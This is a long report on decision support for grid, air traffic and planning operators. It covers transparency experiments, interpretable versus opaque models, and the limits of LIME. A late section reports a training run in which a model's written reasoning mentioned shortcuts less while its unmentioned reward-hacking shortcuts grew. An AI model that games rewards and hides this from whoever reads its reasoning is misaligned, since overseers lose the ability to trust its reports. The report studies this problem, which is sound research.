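Miller's proposal to show people evidence instead of a recommendation implies that people would study the charts more carefully when no vehicle is marked as best. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, giving 142 students 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Some students saw no extra information, some saw the software's final scores and some also saw how it had calculated them. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

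Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. They also decided faster with one, taking 16.1 seconds rather than 17.4. Without a recommendation, they scrutinised the information slightly more, correctly judging whether it was accurate on 94% of missions rather than 93%.

The extra information improved choices significantly only when a recommendation came with it. In those missions, students with extra information were right 91% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the software. But the difference in benefit between missions with and without a recommendation was not significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't show that explanations need a recommendation to be useful. It does count against the idea that they become much more useful without one, at least in a task with two options and software that is usually right. Miller's proposal, though,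 is for decisions with more options and more time.

The experiment also complicates the finding that transparency saves time. Students given extra information took 17.8 seconds, compared with 14.2 for those given none. Among students given the information, those who could see the calculations took 15.7 seconds and those who saw only the final scores took 19.9. Showing only the scores may be the worst of the three options for a hurried operator, who has to reconstruct the calculations to check them. Gegoff and colleagues think their icons and charts were also quicker to take in than the text in some earlier displays.

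### Explanations from a planning agent

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, led by Miller and funded by Australia's defence department, have studied explanations for military planners. They used theories of how people understand complex situations to decide what an AI planning agent should explain to a commander. The university's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that, in a series of experiments, people did better on a resource-allocation task and trusted the agent more with these explanations than without them.

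The university's summary gives no figures for either gain. It also doesn't separate the results for right and wrong advice, so people may have done better because they accepted more of the agent's good plans, as in the vehicle experiments. The result supports giving planners explanations, but it can't show whether they would catch a bad plan.

Later work from the same group gives reason to doubt it. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations helped people finish faster, but they did not reduce the errors people made by relying too heavily on the software, and sometimes increased them.

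Giving explanations only on request can save operators' time. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) studied this approach in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, with agents that propose courses of action. It would suit a planner who already doubts a plan. But a planner who sees nothing wrong with the drone has no reason to open the chart with the missing storm, so nobody may request an explanation for the errors that most need one.

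### What the vehicle task makes easy

The fuller display was unusually well suited to revealing the Recommender's mistakes. Every wrong recommendation occurred because the Recommender missed or miscalculated a condition that the map showed correctly, and the charts covered exactly those conditions. The charts also showed accurately what the Recommender had counted, because the researchers had designed both the charts and the Recommender. A student with enough time and attention could have caught every error, but students with the fuller display still accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations in the 2024 experiment.

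The display may have had two opposite effects on error detection. It made a missing storm easier to see, but it also gave students finished scores, so fewer of them may have worked out the answer themselves. With the simpler display, a student who did the arithmetic could discover a mistake by getting a different answer. Eye tracking could show whether students compared the charts with the map or only read the totals.

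In a real operation, the map could be wrong too. If a bridge on the ground vehicle's route collapsed an hour ago and nobody has updated the map, the charts will match the map but the recommendation will still be bad. The fuller display would probably make a commander more willing to accept that recommendation. To catch the error, the commander would need a report from the area, or at least a note of when someone last checked the route.

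The students also got feedback that commanders lack. They found out within seconds whether the Recommender had been right, 200 times in two hours. A commander sees only how the chosen vehicle did, and may wait weeks for the next comparable case. Without such feedback, people would be slower to learn which mistakes the software makes. The fuller display might then help more, because it shows them the mistakes, or less, because they don't know what to look for.

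Experts may also use the displays differently from students. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies of trained people in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, who generally performed better with more transparency. But these experts were often supervising automation that was already acting, and had to decide when to step in, rather than choosing between Plan A and Plan B. Tatasciore and colleagues also advise being careful with transparency when decisions are urgent, as they can be in navigation.

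## Evidence from power grid and air traffic control rooms

Grid operators and air traffic controllers have years of training that the students in the vehicle experiments lacked, and they often have their own plan before the software suggests one. Employers can rarely spare them for research, so most studies are very small. The tools range from a laboratory prototype to a planning system that the United States extended nationwide in November 2026.

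### Several remedies on one screen

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool checks for overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to prevent them by changing switches in substations. The tool uses quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for a set of good plans that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the best plan it can find.

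*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator uses the tool. The operator first opens a table for the default strategy, finds the hours with overloads, and checks which lines are affected and how badly. The operator then adds the tool's strategies to the table, picks the most promising one, and checks its details in the same way. A drawing of the substation shows which switches to change.

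A simplified table for one evening, with constructed figures, might look like this:

| | Highest line loading | Hours with an overload | Switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default strategy | 110% | 3 | 0 |
| Strategy 1 | 97% | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 94% | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 90% | 0 | 4 |

Each row contains evidence for and against a strategy, which is the kind of support Miller proposes. Strategy 1 is simple but leaves a thin margin. Strategy 3 leaves a wide margin, but someone has to arrange four switching actions, often by telephone. If flows were 5% higher than forecast, strategy 1 would cause an overload (97% × 1.05 = 101.9%) and the other two would not. An operator who distrusts the forecast therefore has a reason to accept some extra work.

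The steps that Viebahn and colleagues list tell the operator what each strategy would do to the grid, but not how the optimiser found it. The predicted effects are probably more useful to know, since an operator can compare predicted loadings with those on other evenings. But the predictions for every strategy depend on the same data, so comparing the strategies wouldn't reveal that a crew has just disconnected a line if the data don't yet show it.

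### The 2025 evaluation

Only eight people, all senior operators, used GridOptions at the time of the evaluation, and all eight took part. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room while the researchers noted whether the operator found the correct next step alone, with help or not at all. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average task success score was 90 out of 100.

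These tasks tested whether operators could navigate the screens, so an operator could get full marks and still choose a poor strategy on a difficult evening.

The eight operators also filled in a questionnaire, and their average trust score was 69. It covered their confidence in AI decision support in general and their willingness to use this tool every day. They had little experience with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them, and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. Whether 69 is too high or too low depends on how often GridOptions is right, which the evaluation did not measure.

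Three of the eight participants then used the tool freely and rated it. Usability averaged 92 out of 100, and workload was zero, the lowest possible score. The researchers had picked two of the three for doing especially well on the tasks, so the other five might have been less enthusiastic. Within usability, the lowest marks were for how well the parts of the tool fitted together. Two of the five researchers worked at TenneT, which gave the team good access to operators but also an interest in a good result.

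The most important gap is that no trial included a poor recommendation, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The operators therefore had nothing to reject, so CR can't be calculated. They might have spotted a plan that overloaded another line, or accepted it because the tool's earlier recommendations had been right. They also worked without stress, and Viebahn and colleagues say that a heavier workload could have produced different results.

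The tool is designed to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the evaluation did not test whether it reduces either. TenneT could test this by adding a strategy with a hidden flaw to some of the tables and counting how often operators chose it. In other tables, every strategy could be flawed. This second test would probably be harder, because an operator looking for the best of several strategies may not consider that all of them are bad.

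### Less time, better forecasts

For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to TenneT operators think aloud during two control-room sessions. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Forecasts usually improve as the forecast hour approaches, but operators then have less time to act.

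Koster and colleagues sketched a different way of working for each of three stages:

| | Forecast uncertainty | What the operator needs | What the operator tells the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High | Plans for several possible congestion patterns | Which forecasts to study |
| Same day | Medium | A set of plans to carry out in stages | Which switches to keep fixed while it searches again |
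| Real time | Low | One plan that works now | Where to search and for how long |

A day ahead, for example, the grid might overload in different places depending on which of four weather forecasts is right. The operator asks for remedies under two of the forecasts, has the software test each remedy under the other forecast, and looks for a plan that works under both. The operator doesn't have to commit to the plan yet. After an unexpected outage, the operator instead tells the software to search one region for less than five minutes and picks from the results.

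This fits the earlier inequality for deciding whether a check is worthwhile. As the deadline approaches, a plan is less likely to fail because of a bad forecast, and operators have less time to spare for checking. Both changes make a long explanation less useful, unless the loss from a wrong decision also rises steeply. An explanation of why two forecasts differ could help operators the day before but get in their way during an outage.

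The sketched design would also let operators add their own knowledge to the plan. In GridOptions, information goes only from the software to the operator. An operator who knows that a substation can't be used tonight can reject the strategies that use it, but can't ask for better ones. In the proposed design, the operator would enter that fact as a constraint and the software would search again. Koster and colleagues have not tested the design with users, so its benefits are still conjecture.

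### A recommender that the user ignored

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested an early prototype of ACAT, a neural network that recommends control actions to keep a grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. The study compared using the tool with and without its recommendations in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It had only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of control rooms.

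The engineer solved each scenario once with ACAT and once without it, on different days. Trials lasted about ten minutes. Speed and the number of actions were slightly better without the tool, but the differences were not statistically significant. Heart-rate measurements suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with ACAT, perhaps because the engineer was closely checking advice that seemed doubtful.

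The engineer often disregarded the advice and used the operations manual and personal experience instead. Average ratings for different aspects of trust in ACAT ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. Part of the problem was that ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation before using it. The advice also departed from normal operating procedures.

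Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also consider improving the tool's performance. One person's reaction to a prototype can't establish this in general, but it illustrates how an explanation could address the wrong problem. If ACAT had given a reason for each action but still used numbers for substations, the engineer would have had even more to translate.

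Operators can often fix the same problem in several ways, so researchers can't mark one plan as correct. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the study, measures performance by completion time and two penalties. One penalty rises with the number and size of the changes an operator makes, and the other adds up how far equipment remains outside its limits. TenneT could score choices among several strategies in a similar way.

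*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators saw automation as essential because a more volatile power system needs more active balancing. But they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because employers had given them too many tools in the past and left outdated ones in use. The sample is too small to represent the region's operators, and the survey measured attitudes rather than decisions. Still, operators who already have too many screens may see an explanation panel as one more thing to monitor.

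### Advice that matches the controller's own plan

Air traffic researchers have more directly compared displays with and without explanations. Much of their work concerns conflicts, in which two aircraft will pass too close to each other unless a controller changes the course or altitude of at least one.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) summarises the design of MAHALO, a European project that tested automated advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft, in simulations with air traffic control officers (ATCOs). The researchers varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts (its conformance) and how much the display explained. The baseline display showed the advice as a vector. A second added a diagram of the possible solutions, and a third also had a table explaining what the automation was doing, when,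 how and why.

Conformance affected the results, which included acceptance, agreement, workload and controllers' opinions. Controllers also got explanations at two levels of detail, but the amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on these results. This counts against the strong claim for this task, although the explanations could have had small effects that the simulations missed.

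Advice can correct a controller's mistake only when it differs from the controller's plan. A tool that always conformed would repeat the controller's errors and appear to confirm them, so the result does not mean that developers should simply copy each controller's style.

Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared a display that showed only the proposed solution with two that also explained it. One explanation marked good areas for a solution in green and bad areas in red. The other added a timeline, a less efficient alternative and advice on what to do if the controller acted late. Controllers preferred the display without an explanation. In a separate task on take-off delays, they complained that charts of the most influential factors were not relevant to operations. These are preferences, so the less popular displays might still have led to better decisions, although controllers are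 unlikely to consult a chart they find irrelevant when aircraft are converging.

### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy and colleagues thought earlier projects had started from researchers' own ideas of a good explanation, so they interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. For each of 11 purposes, they said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

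| Purpose or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Understanding why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the AI | 4 of 8 |
| The advice matches the controller's own plan | 1 of 8, and only on request |

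All eight said they would accept advice that matched their own plan, and seven said they would need no explanation for it, understandably, since they already had reasons for the plan. But they would then be unlikely to look for an explanation when they and the software had made the same mistake, such as overlooking a third aircraft.

Controllers differed on whether they wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the system's advice. Some thought it could change their minds by revealing something they had missed. Others didn't want one after they had rejected the advice, or thought it would take too long to read. When they doubted the system itself, five of the eight considered explanations unnecessary, and one of them pointed out that a person who distrusts a system will also be sceptical of its explanations. This suggests that explanations may do little to persuade the operators who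 trust a tool least.

Demand for explanations was highest for the uses that controllers considered least important. On average, they ranked safety first, and reports and conversations with supervisors last, although the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Two of the six who wanted to learn from the AI or understand its different advice said they needed those explanations mainly after live work. For live traffic, controllers suggested a "Why?" button or a few keywords, such as the new headings of the two aircraft, but they wanted more detail when replaying a situation later.

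The European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explanations for users from those for designers and auditors, and says that explanations should be given at an appropriate time. These interviews suggest that the needs of one group of users, controllers, also differ between handling traffic and training or writing reports. All eight interviewees remembered explanations as very important in their own training, where an instructor could pause the simulator to give one.

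The study is preliminary, and the controllers judged imagined advice. Even if they were a random sample, a result of seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Also, a controller who says that no explanation is necessary might still catch more errors with one.

### SMART in American airspace

The largest new system plans traffic earlier, when people have more time to consider its advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) over Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026). Specialists can see where aircraft are going, how much traffic the airspace system can handle and where congestion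 or weather may cause problems.

SMART forecasts these problems and recommends departure times, routes and arrival order. For example, it might suggest that a flight leave a little later or avoid a sector that storms will fill with diverted traffic. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART gives controllers and airlines a shared picture of schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions, and updates its recommendations during the day. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

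That description covers forecasts and recommendations but doesn't mention reasons for individual recommendations. A controller might see that a storm is approaching but not why SMART recommended moving one flight rather than another. The reasons could matter if, for instance, SMART had used an outdated staffing figure, although displaying the staffing figures might be enough to reveal the mistake.

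FAA specialists in Washington validate the AI's recommendations before sending them to facilities around the country, where local controllers can accept or decline them, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026).

Suppose that the specialists and the controllers each accept 92% of correct recommendations and reject 60% of wrong ones, and that they judge independently. Then 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of wrong recommendations would get through both reviews, compared with 40% after one, but so would only 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 85% of correct ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile if declining a better route adds only a few minutes to a flight. But the second review will catch fewer errors than this if controllers assume that the specialists have already checked everything.

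Like the FAA, Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has said that SMART is for planning ahead and that humans will continue to separate aircraft. SMART's developer, Air Space Intelligence, and another vendor, Thales, said in Politico's *AI in the sky* (2026) that the project would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions. They expected it to make controllers' jobs easier by reducing congestion before it occurs.

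The division limits the harm one bad recommendation can do, but a plan can still affect safety by sending too many aircraft into one sector. The developer's experience may not show how well SMART handles that risk. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt whether technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale to the national airspace.

### The evidence for SMART so far

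According to Slashdot's summary, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by November, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That adds up to about 30 hours, from three or four flights a day. These results are encouraging, but they leave out the recommendations that people declined and any delays the new routes caused to other flights, so they can't be used to calculate H, CR or even SMART's accuracy.

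US lawmakers asked for much of the missing information in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They said they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and had heard that some frontline staff got a few days' notice of the launch or none. They also warned of automation bias among overworked controllers. Their questions included how much weight controllers should give to SMART, whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had accepted, and how the FAA recorded overrides.

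The lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it had answered them. A week earlier, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the FAA's head had eased some of the worries of Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman, by his own account.

The FAA went ahead with the expansion 51 days after SMART's launch, although the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use. On 11 November, Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, reported that the agency was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres that manage flights between airports. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, confirmed the next day that the system covered them all.

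A gradual expansion would have let the FAA compare centres that had SMART with similar centres that didn't. The FAA could still compare two versions of the display, for example by showing reasons for recommendations at some centres and not at others. SMART's advice concerns flights that haven't left yet, so staff would often have time to read a short reason, whereas a controller with two converging aircraft may not.

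### What a small group of operators can establish

Studies with a few operators are good at finding practical faults. One engineer was enough to discover that ACAT used the wrong names for substations. The GridOptions evaluation, with eight operators, showed that people could learn to use the tool. Neither study can establish whether explanations improve decisions, because the GridOptions evaluation had no version with less information for comparison, and the ACAT study compared using the tool with not using it.

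MAHALO and ARTIMATION compared explanations with simpler displays in simulated traffic, where a mistake can't cause a real collision. Controllers might study an explanation more carefully in real traffic, or have less time for it. The reported results also don't separate right and wrong advice, so if an explanation helped controllers reject errors, that benefit could have gone unnoticed.

TenneT could run a stronger test with the same eight operators. If each operator judged 12 planted errors with the full GridOptions table and 12 with a simpler one, the test would give 96 decisions about wrong recommendations per display, close to the 95 needed in the earlier example. If one recommendation in four was wrong and each case took ten minutes, as in the ACAT study, each operator would spend 16 hours in the simulator. The test would actually need somewhat more decisions, because all eight operators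 would judge the same errors. TenneT could spread the sessions over a year of regular training.

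## Whether interpretable systems must be less accurate, and whether explanations are true to the system

A company that wants operators to see the reasons for a recommendation can either add explanations to an opaque tool or build a tool that people can read. A readable tool removes any doubt about whether the explanation is true, but many engineers expect it to be less accurate.

### The disputed trade-off

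Rudin, who opposes black boxes in high-stakes decisions, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data, such as vital signs or line loadings, where each input means something to a person. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a co-written tutorial, Rudin also doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model. Readable models would be expected to do well partly because the same data usually permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, and some of these may be short enough to read.

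INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a comparison on nearly 100 standard datasets, in areas such as pricing and medical diagnosis. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy. This supports the claim that explainable models can often match opaque ones, but not that they always can. The comparison also used classification tasks, in which each case is independent. In allocation, each decision changes the options for the next, because a ventilator given to one patient is unavailable to another.

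The opposing view is that allocation is too complex for simple models. Sinan, the cloud manager from the first section, must choose among about 7.78 × 10⁵⁵ possible allocations. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two readable rules, which add processors to a component when its use rises above one threshold and remove them when it falls below another. Sinan needed 16.3% fewer active processors on average than the more cautious rule. The less cautious rule saved more processors but missed the service's speed target, because it never added capacity to a front-end server whose use stayed below the threshold.

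Readable rules did worse here, but people had set the thresholds by hand, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a readable model on Sinan's data. Choosing well among a huge number of options also does not necessarily require a complicated rule. For example, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to put 50 patients in order, but anyone can sort them by a single score.

Both sides tend to assume that people understand simple models better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this on two public-policy problems in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input, and how well people thought they understood the model. They found that opaque models could be as understandable as supposedly readable ones, and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understandability. They suggest that the readable models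 had weaknesses of their own and that extra information about a model may confuse people. This doesn't contradict Rudin on accuracy, but it means that a company should test whether its operators understand a readable tool.

### A decision tree for scarce ventilators

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used one to decide who should get a ventilator when there are too few. Their data came from 807 COVID-19 patients whom hospitals in the Bronx put on ventilators in spring 2020. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the researchers knew how each patient fared with one. They also had each patient's SOFA score, which rises with the number and severity of failing organs.

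In the model, doctors make a decision when a patient first needs a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours. The model assigns a far higher cost to a death than to a survival, and adds to the cost when a patient uses a ventilator for a long time, because others can't use it. The algorithm starts with the last decision. It works out the expected cost of continuing and of stopping for each state a patient could be in, and picks the decision tree with the lowest total cost across all states. It repeats this for each earlier decision in turn, assuming doctors will later use the trees it has already chosen.

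Computing the best policy of any complexity and then fitting a tree to it would be simpler, but the best decision on the first day is worked out assuming the best decisions on later days. If the tree changes those later decisions, the first one may no longer be right.

The simplest resulting tree uses only the SOFA score. It excludes patients with a score of 11 or more at the start and 10 or more at the later checks. New York State's 2015 guidelines use the same score but are stricter, since they also allow taking a ventilator away from a patient who scores above 7 and isn't improving.

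Grand-Clément and colleagues then simulated a shortage, with 180 ventilators instead of the 253 in use at the peak. They assumed that 99% of patients denied a ventilator would die. With enough ventilators, 543 of the 807 patients had died.

| Policy | Average deaths | Deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree using the SOFA score | 574.1 | 31.1 |
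| Best policy in the model, not readable | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree prevents 22% of the deaths that the shortage causes under the New York guidelines. But making the policy readable results in 5.6 more deaths. That is about 1% of all deaths or a 22% increase in deaths due to the shortage, so a hospital could truthfully describe the loss as either tiny or substantial.

These figures probably overstate how well both computed policies perform, because the researchers tested the policies on resampled records of the same patients used to develop them. New York's guidelines did not have this advantage, since experts wrote them years before the disease appeared. The unreadable policy is also the best only in a simplified model that considers one patient at a time, so the actual loss in performance from using a readable policy could be larger or smaller.

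Using more information about patients didn't reduce deaths. A tree that also used age led to more deaths than the SOFA tree, partly because it excluded about 234 patients instead of 192. A tree that used other illnesses and demographic data did about as well as the SOFA tree. With only 807 patients, each extra input leaves fewer similar cases to learn from, which favours simple models.

A rule can also be easy to read and still perform badly. More than 40% of the patients whom the New York guidelines excluded at the first decision would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients, so excluding patients by lottery would have done better at that stage.

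### Turning a neural network into a tree

Engineers can also train an opaque system first and then replace it with a readable copy. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) present Metis, a tool they built to do this for neural networks that control computer networks.

Metis records what the neural network does in many situations and trains a decision tree to imitate it. Because the tree imitates the network imperfectly, its decisions soon lead to situations that were not recorded. Metis then hands control back to the network, adds the network's choices to the training examples and retrains the tree, repeating this until the tree's behaviour stays close to the network's.

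Some mistakes matter more than others, so Metis samples each situation s with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the reward the neural network can expect from that point on, and min Q(s, a) is the expected reward after the worst possible action. If a video player's buffer is nearly empty, a large download will freeze the video, so the expected reward might fall from 10 to 2. With a fuller buffer, it might fall only to 9. The first situation would then appear eight times as often in the training examples. Finally, Metis prunes branches that add little.

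For Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality of streamed video, pruning cut the tree from as many as 1,000 end points to 200, and viewing quality stayed within 0.6% of the original neural network's. For AuTO, which schedules traffic in a data centre, the loss was under 2%. The neural networks had improved on earlier methods by 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO, so the trees kept most of the gain.

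The readable AuTO tree did better than the neural network because it was small and therefore faster. The network took 62 milliseconds per decision, by which time short transfers had finished. The tree was about 27 times faster, so it could schedule more of the traffic, and it cut the average completion time by 1.5% on one set of traffic and 4.4% on another.

Converting the neural network to a tree also made a fault easier to fix. Pensieve rarely used two of its six quality settings. On a connection that suited one of them, it used that setting only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between a lower and a higher one. Meng and colleagues added more examples of the two rarely used settings to the tree's training data, and the resulting tree did about 1% better on average than the original neural network.

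A company that runs the tree doesn't need to ask whether the tree is faithful to the neural network, because the tree makes the decisions. But Meng and colleagues say it would be hard to train a tree from scratch that performs as well. Following Rudin's advice may therefore sometimes mean building an opaque model first.

It is less clear how readable the trees are. A balanced tree with 200 end points takes about eight questions per decision, so an engineer can follow any one decision but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Unlike Bell and colleagues, Meng and colleagues didn't test whether engineers could anticipate the system's choices, and measured only its performance.

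Metis also can't convert every controller into a tree, because trees can't faithfully copy neural networks that carry a memory of earlier inputs. For routing across a whole network, Metis keeps the neural network as the controller and highlights the links that matter most to each route. Engineers who need to move traffic off a route can use the highlights to guess which alternative will be faster. These guesses were clearly right in 72% of 750 test comparisons. Meng and colleagues outline the same method for mobile networks but tested it only on routing.

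A power grid is more like the routing problem than the video player, because switching in one place changes flows elsewhere. Bastianel and colleagues think approximate switching rules are possible but have not built them, so they give no figure for how much worse such rules would perform.

### Making the rule part of the decision

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system meant to produce a readable rule for each decision. A language model reads a description of the situation and proposes five rules. A small neural network, trained by trial and error, selects one, and the language model then uses it to choose an action.

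In one test, the system had to decide when to issue public heat warnings, with a limited number for the season. The rule allows a warning when the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings remain. For example, the system would issue a warning if the heat index were 107°F and four remained. In two other tests, it had to allocate a few wireless monitors among mothers who had recently given birth.

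With equal training, the rule-based system did better than a standard opaque method in all three simulations. The researchers then gave the opaque method 50 times as much training. The rule-based system was still better at issuing heat warnings, but worse in both simulations of monitor allocation. Using rules may therefore be a disadvantage only when engineers have the resources to train the opaque method fully. Each result is the average of only three training runs.

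The training reward included points for clear, specific rules. When the researchers removed those points in the heat-warning test, the rules became vaguer but the warnings hardly improved, which suggests that clearer rules made the warnings hardly any worse, at least in that test.

Since the system selects the rule before the action, the rule can influence the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the language model also receives a full description of the situation and its own earlier notes, so it could choose an action for reasons other than the rule. The selected rule also doesn't show why the neural network chose it over the other four.

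In a survey, 40 people generally preferred this system's explanations to those of a language model that reasoned without selected rules, but this doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. A better test would swap the selected rule for a conflicting one and leave everything else unchanged. If the system issued a heat warning under both rules, the selected rule didn't determine its decision.

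### How correlated inputs can mislead LIME

LIME, the post-hoc method from the first section, fits a simple formula to a neural network's outputs f(z) for altered copies of one input, z₁, z₂ and so on. It chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ − b)².

The factor πᵢ is larger for copies closer to the original.

Zhang and colleagues altered the figures for resource use at moments close to slowdowns and fitted one such formula to the pooled data. It pointed to a database and then to two measures of the database's memory: cached data and the other memory its process was using. They then turned off the copying to disk that was causing most of the slowdowns. When they ran LIME again, the database was much less important.

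LIME can mislead when inputs move together. Suppose, in a constructed example, that cached memory c and process memory m are equal at every moment in the training data. Three neural networks could then have learned different formulas for the delay in milliseconds:

| Formula the network learned | Forecast when c = m = 4 | LIME's weight on c | LIME's weight on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10c | 40 | 10 | 0 |
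| 5c + 5m | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 25c − 15m | 40 | 25 | −15 |

The networks give the same forecast for every real moment, so no accuracy test on such data could distinguish them. But LIME changes c and m separately and gives three different explanations. According to the third, using more process memory would speed up the service, which nothing in the data supports.

Each explanation is faithful, because each network would respond that way to the altered copies. But those copies combine values that never occurred together, so the weights are a poor guide to the service. An engineer could change c and m together to keep the copies realistic. LIME could then give only their joint weight of 10, which is all the data can support. On a power grid, the flows on two parallel lines may also rise and fall together. An operator who read that only one of them mattered might wrongly stop watching the other.

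Zhang and colleagues changed the service itself and most of the slowdowns disappeared, which is stronger evidence than the weights. An operator usually can't run such an experiment on a live grid, but can run one in a simulator.

Researchers often measure faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the system's output. Meng and colleagues found that their trees mispredicted the two controllers' choices less often than LIME did. If an explanation predicted the system's output perfectly, a company could run the explanation instead of the system, as it can with a Metis tree. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and an operator can't easily tell which. This supports Rudin's advice to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

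### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model's explanation can be unfaithful in another way. If the model gives its recommendation before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the recommendation. If it writes its reasoning first, that text can influence the recommendation, but the model still has the original data as input at every step, so it can reach the recommendation in a way the text never mentions.

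Training can make a model's explanations less true to how it reached its answers, because it usually rewards good results or answers that people like, and neither requires an accurate explanation. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

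Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

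If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1). Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

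Written reasoning can still be useful. Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a reader could have caught those. But an explanation that reveals no problem is weak evidence that there is none, especially if the developer trained the model to write explanations that readers approve of. If a grid company rewarded its tool for explanations that operators rated highly, the explanations might become more pleasing without becoming more truthful.

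The company could test the stated reasons by changing the facts they mention. Suppose the tool recommends Plan A "because the second line stays below 98%". Engineers could raise the forecast until that line reached 103%, then run the tool again. If it still recommended Plan A and gave the same reason, the explanation would be false. If it switched to Plan B, the limit would probably be affecting the recommendation, although unmentioned factors might be affecting it too.

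### When the choice is real

A company has to choose between accuracy and interpretability only if its engineers have seriously tried to build a readable model and that model still does worse than an opaque one on new cases, including emergencies. The Sinan study's comparison of a well-trained neural network with two hand-set thresholds isn't enough to show this.

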